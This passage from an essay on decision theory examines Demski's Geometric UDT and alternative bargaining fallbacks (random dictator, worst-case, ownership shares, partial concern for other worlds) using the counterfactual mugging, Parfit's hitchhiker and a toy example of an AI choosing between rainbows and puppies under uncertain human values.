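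But if the puppy hypothesis has a probability of only 4%, the agent may leave it out of the coalition too. The AI could then make rainbows everywhere even after learning that humans love puppies, which is the outcome Demski wanted to prevent. The outcome can also depend heavily on which hypotheses are in the coalition. If the agent leaves out both statue hypotheses, the bargain gives no weight to statues, but if it leaves out only one, the bargain fully satisfies the other.

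The last row of the table is more worrying because it describes the case Demski proposed the coalition for. If every hypothesis is as likely as its opposite, a coalition without opposed pairs contains at most half the total probability. It can't include human values with very high probability unless the prior already makes them much more likely than their opposites. Someone would have to put that knowledge into the prior, since an updateless agent doesn't revise its prior when it meets people.

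Demski thought someone could probably improve on Geometric UDT. When he last edited LessWrong's page on open-minded updatelessness, in May 2026, the Geometric UDT post was still the newest of the three listed there.

### Whether the average should decide

In a comment on Demski's post, cousin_it, whose earlier discussion with Demski had helped inspire the proposal, argued for making rainbows everywhere. cousin_it suspected that this answer seems wrong only because real people have more structure than the example gives them. They want to follow a process they trust to settle what they value, rather than treat their values as a bet at even odds, and a well-built AI would follow that process too. Without this extra structure, cousin_it thought, updateless averaging gives the right answer.

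Demski's defense of Geometric UDT relied on reading the even odds as uncertainty about people's true values. cousin_it answered that if both sets of possible values care equally about both universes, this reading makes no difference and averaging is still right. An unfinished draft that Demski included with his reply partly concedes this, acknowledging that the usual reason for wanting an AI to match its values to ours assumes that our values are not nosy.

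Demski's principle is that people should prefer a policy they know is better by their true values. This is hard to dispute, but it isn't a reason to choose Geometric UDT over averaging. If a policy is better under every hypothesis, its average is also higher, whatever probabilities the agent gives the hypotheses, so an expected-value agent will choose it too. The two rules disagree only when each policy is better under some hypothesis. In the nosy example, someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is true also doesn't know whether rainbows everywhere or matching is better by their true values.

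Demski compares his reasoning to that of a frequentist statistician, who assumes that a population has some true average and looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever that average is. He mentions Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent has no definite probabilities, as another possible defense, though not the one he had in mind. One common rule for such an agent is to choose the policy with the best worst case. In the nosy example, matching guarantees 90 and rainbows everywhere guarantees nothing. The AI can guarantee at most about 94.7, by filling about 47% of the two universes with rainbows and the rest with puppies.

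The same rule refuses to pay Omega at any level of wealth, since refusing loses nothing and paying may lose $100. It pays if Omega asks for payment whether the coin lands heads or tails, because the agent then gains $9,900 either way. Geometric UDT gives the same answers in both cases when heads and tails are separate parties. But Nesov specifies that the coin is fair, so an agent that ignores the probabilities discards information it has.

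*In defense of open minded UDT* gives Demski better support. It argues that Alice can think Bob's beliefs, or her own later ones, are more accurate than her current beliefs without being able to write them down, so her present numbers are not final. This is a good reason for an AI to keep investigating what people value, but a weaker reason to bargain, because an expected-value agent would also consult Bob if it expected his beliefs to improve its choice. cousin_it seems right about the example as Demski states it, and Demski may well be right that its numbers would misdescribe real people. Neither point helps the self in the mugged world, where nobody doubts that the agent wants money.

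### Choosing a different fallback

Whether tails can block a payment depends on what tails would get without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible fallbacks for bargains between moral theories, including doing nothing and a *random dictator*, a lottery in which each theory chooses the act with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

In the mugging, paying is best for the heads world and refusing is best for the tails world, so the random dictator pays half the time. To compare the fallbacks, suppose the agent can randomize, paying on tails with probability *q* and getting the prize on heads with the same probability. If it starts with W dollars, its expected wealth is W + 10,000*q* on heads and W − 100*q* on tails. The table gives the value of *q* that maximizes the product of the two worlds' gains over each fallback.

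| Fallback | Agent with $100 | Agent with $500 | Agent with $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 in each world | 49.5% | 100% | 100% |
| What an updateful agent would do | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doing nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictator | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Worst result available to each party | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a fallback of $0, the agent always pays if it has more than about $202. An agent with $100 pays almost half the time, but it never pays under the simple product rule, which treats the two results of the agent's own random choice as separate worlds, one of them worth zero. Here, each party averages over the two results instead. With the random dictator as the fallback, the agent pays exactly 50% of the time, because paying more often would make the tails party worse off and paying less often would make the heads party worse off.

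Demski's second suggestion for the fallback is to act on a hypothesis picked at random. This is also a kind of random dictator, but it picks the hypothesis after the evidence has arrived, when tails has a probability of one, so the agent never pays. If it picked before the toss, the agent would pay with a probability of one half.

This change would usually save the hitchhiker's life. Paying is the better choice if the driver judges correctly, which has a probability of 99%, so the random dictator method selects "pay" 99% of the time. If the hitchhiker makes the draw before meeting the driver, it survives when it draws "pay" and she judges correctly, or when it draws "refuse" and she errs. The chance of this is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%, compared with 1% under Demski's fallback. Unlikely hypotheses still influence the choice, but only in proportion to their probability.

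Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the random dictator is not well defined when a party has several equally good favorites. For example, a rainbow hypothesis that isn't nosy doesn't care what happens in the puppy universe, so its favorite policy could put anything there. A lottery held before the evidence arrives also lacks the guarantee of Demski's fallback, under which no hypothesis expects to do worse than if people had built an updateful AI.

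If the fallback is the worst available result, adding an irrelevant option can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent with $500 could also respond to Omega by burning all its money. This would be terrible for tails and win nothing for heads. But adding the option lowers the fallback for tails from $400 to nothing, which weakens tails' bargaining position so much that the agent now pays every time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar problem, in which a grant-maker receives an application to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. This application shouldn't affect how he chooses among three better ones. Their solution is to use the worst result among the Pareto-optimal options, which would also remove the effect of burning the money.

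With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on whether some of them can make a deal without the rest. If the rainbow and puppy hypotheses can trade without the two opposed statue hypotheses, the statue hypotheses can't block the trade. The agent would then have to decide which side deals to allow, and a deal between two parties can harm a third.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, starts instead from ownership. Each moral theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the theories then bargain. In the mugging, an agent with $200 would give $100 each to heads and tails. Heads can pay Omega with its own money, and tails can't object because it keeps its full share. An agent with less than $200 can't make the payment from the heads share alone. The compromise is attractive, but it assumes that a world that turns out not to be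 actual owned half the money, so someone who thinks the actual self owns everything will still refuse to pay.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task is to find a fallback that makes the theory give satisfactory answers. A fallback chosen this way can't also be independent evidence that refusing Omega is right. Their bargaining approach has the advantage of needing no common unit for comparing moral theories, but this doesn't matter in the mugging, where the payoffs for heads and tails are both in dollars. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected value across moral theories. In the abstract of the published version, they call the comparison an open question.

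### Caring less about other worlds

An agent can also give other worlds less weight without giving any world a veto. Suppose it counts the world it is in at full weight and every other world at a fraction *k*. If *k* is 1, the agent is fully updateless, and if *k* is 0, it is updateful. After a fair coin lands tails, it pays a sum L for a prize G when

*k*G > L.

The difference from a veto is clearest when the prize is barely larger than the payment. With a $101 prize and a $100 payment, a fully updateless expected-value agent pays because it gains 50 cents on average, but an agent that cares even 2% less about the other world refuses.

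| Prize for a $100 payment | *k* must exceed | Wealth must exceed under the product rule | Geometric UDT, heads and tails separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $101 | 99% | $10,100 | refuses |
| $110 | 91% | $1,100 | refuses |
| $200 | 50% | $200 | refuses |
| $10,000 | 1% | $101.01 | refuses |

Many people would probably refuse to pay for a prize of $101 and feel more tempted by one of $10,000. Partial concern fits this pattern at any level of wealth, while Geometric UDT treats the two prizes alike. Under the product rule, the agent follows the pattern only if its wealth is between about $101 and $10,100.

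The drawback is that the agent can disagree with its own earlier plans. Before the toss, it doesn't know which world it is in, so it counts both equally and would agree to pay $100 for the $101 prize. If *k* is one half, then after tails it values the prize at $50.50 and the payment at $100, so it would give up to $49.50 to escape the agreement. With this *k*, the agent changes its mind for any prize between $100 and $200. An agent that follows the product rule or Geometric UDT avoids this conflict because it chooses its policy before the toss.

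Partial concern also does little to solve the problems that led Demski to bargaining. When Omega keeps using the same coin and every dollar is worth the same, an agent with any *k* above 1% pays $100 every week for the $10,000 prize. Lizard World even gains slightly more influence, because the discount reduces the lizards' reward and Omega's prize but not the $100 payment. At even odds between Earth and Lizard World, the reward needed to make the agent refuse Omega falls from $4,950 to $4,900 if *k* is one half, and to $4,500 if *k* is one tenth.

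Some people would set *k* at zero. One commenter on *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* doesn't care about counterfactual worlds because the real world "has its own problems to fix". Another view in that discussion is that the only good reason not to update is an expected future benefit. Someone who accepts this would sign Nesov's contract before the toss, but would refuse to pay an Omega who arrived unannounced.

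A person could also use different weights for different goals. Someone who cares about their own comfort only in the actual world, but about other people in every possible world, would keep their own $100. They would still pay $100 from a charity's budget if Omega would have given the charity $10,000 on heads.
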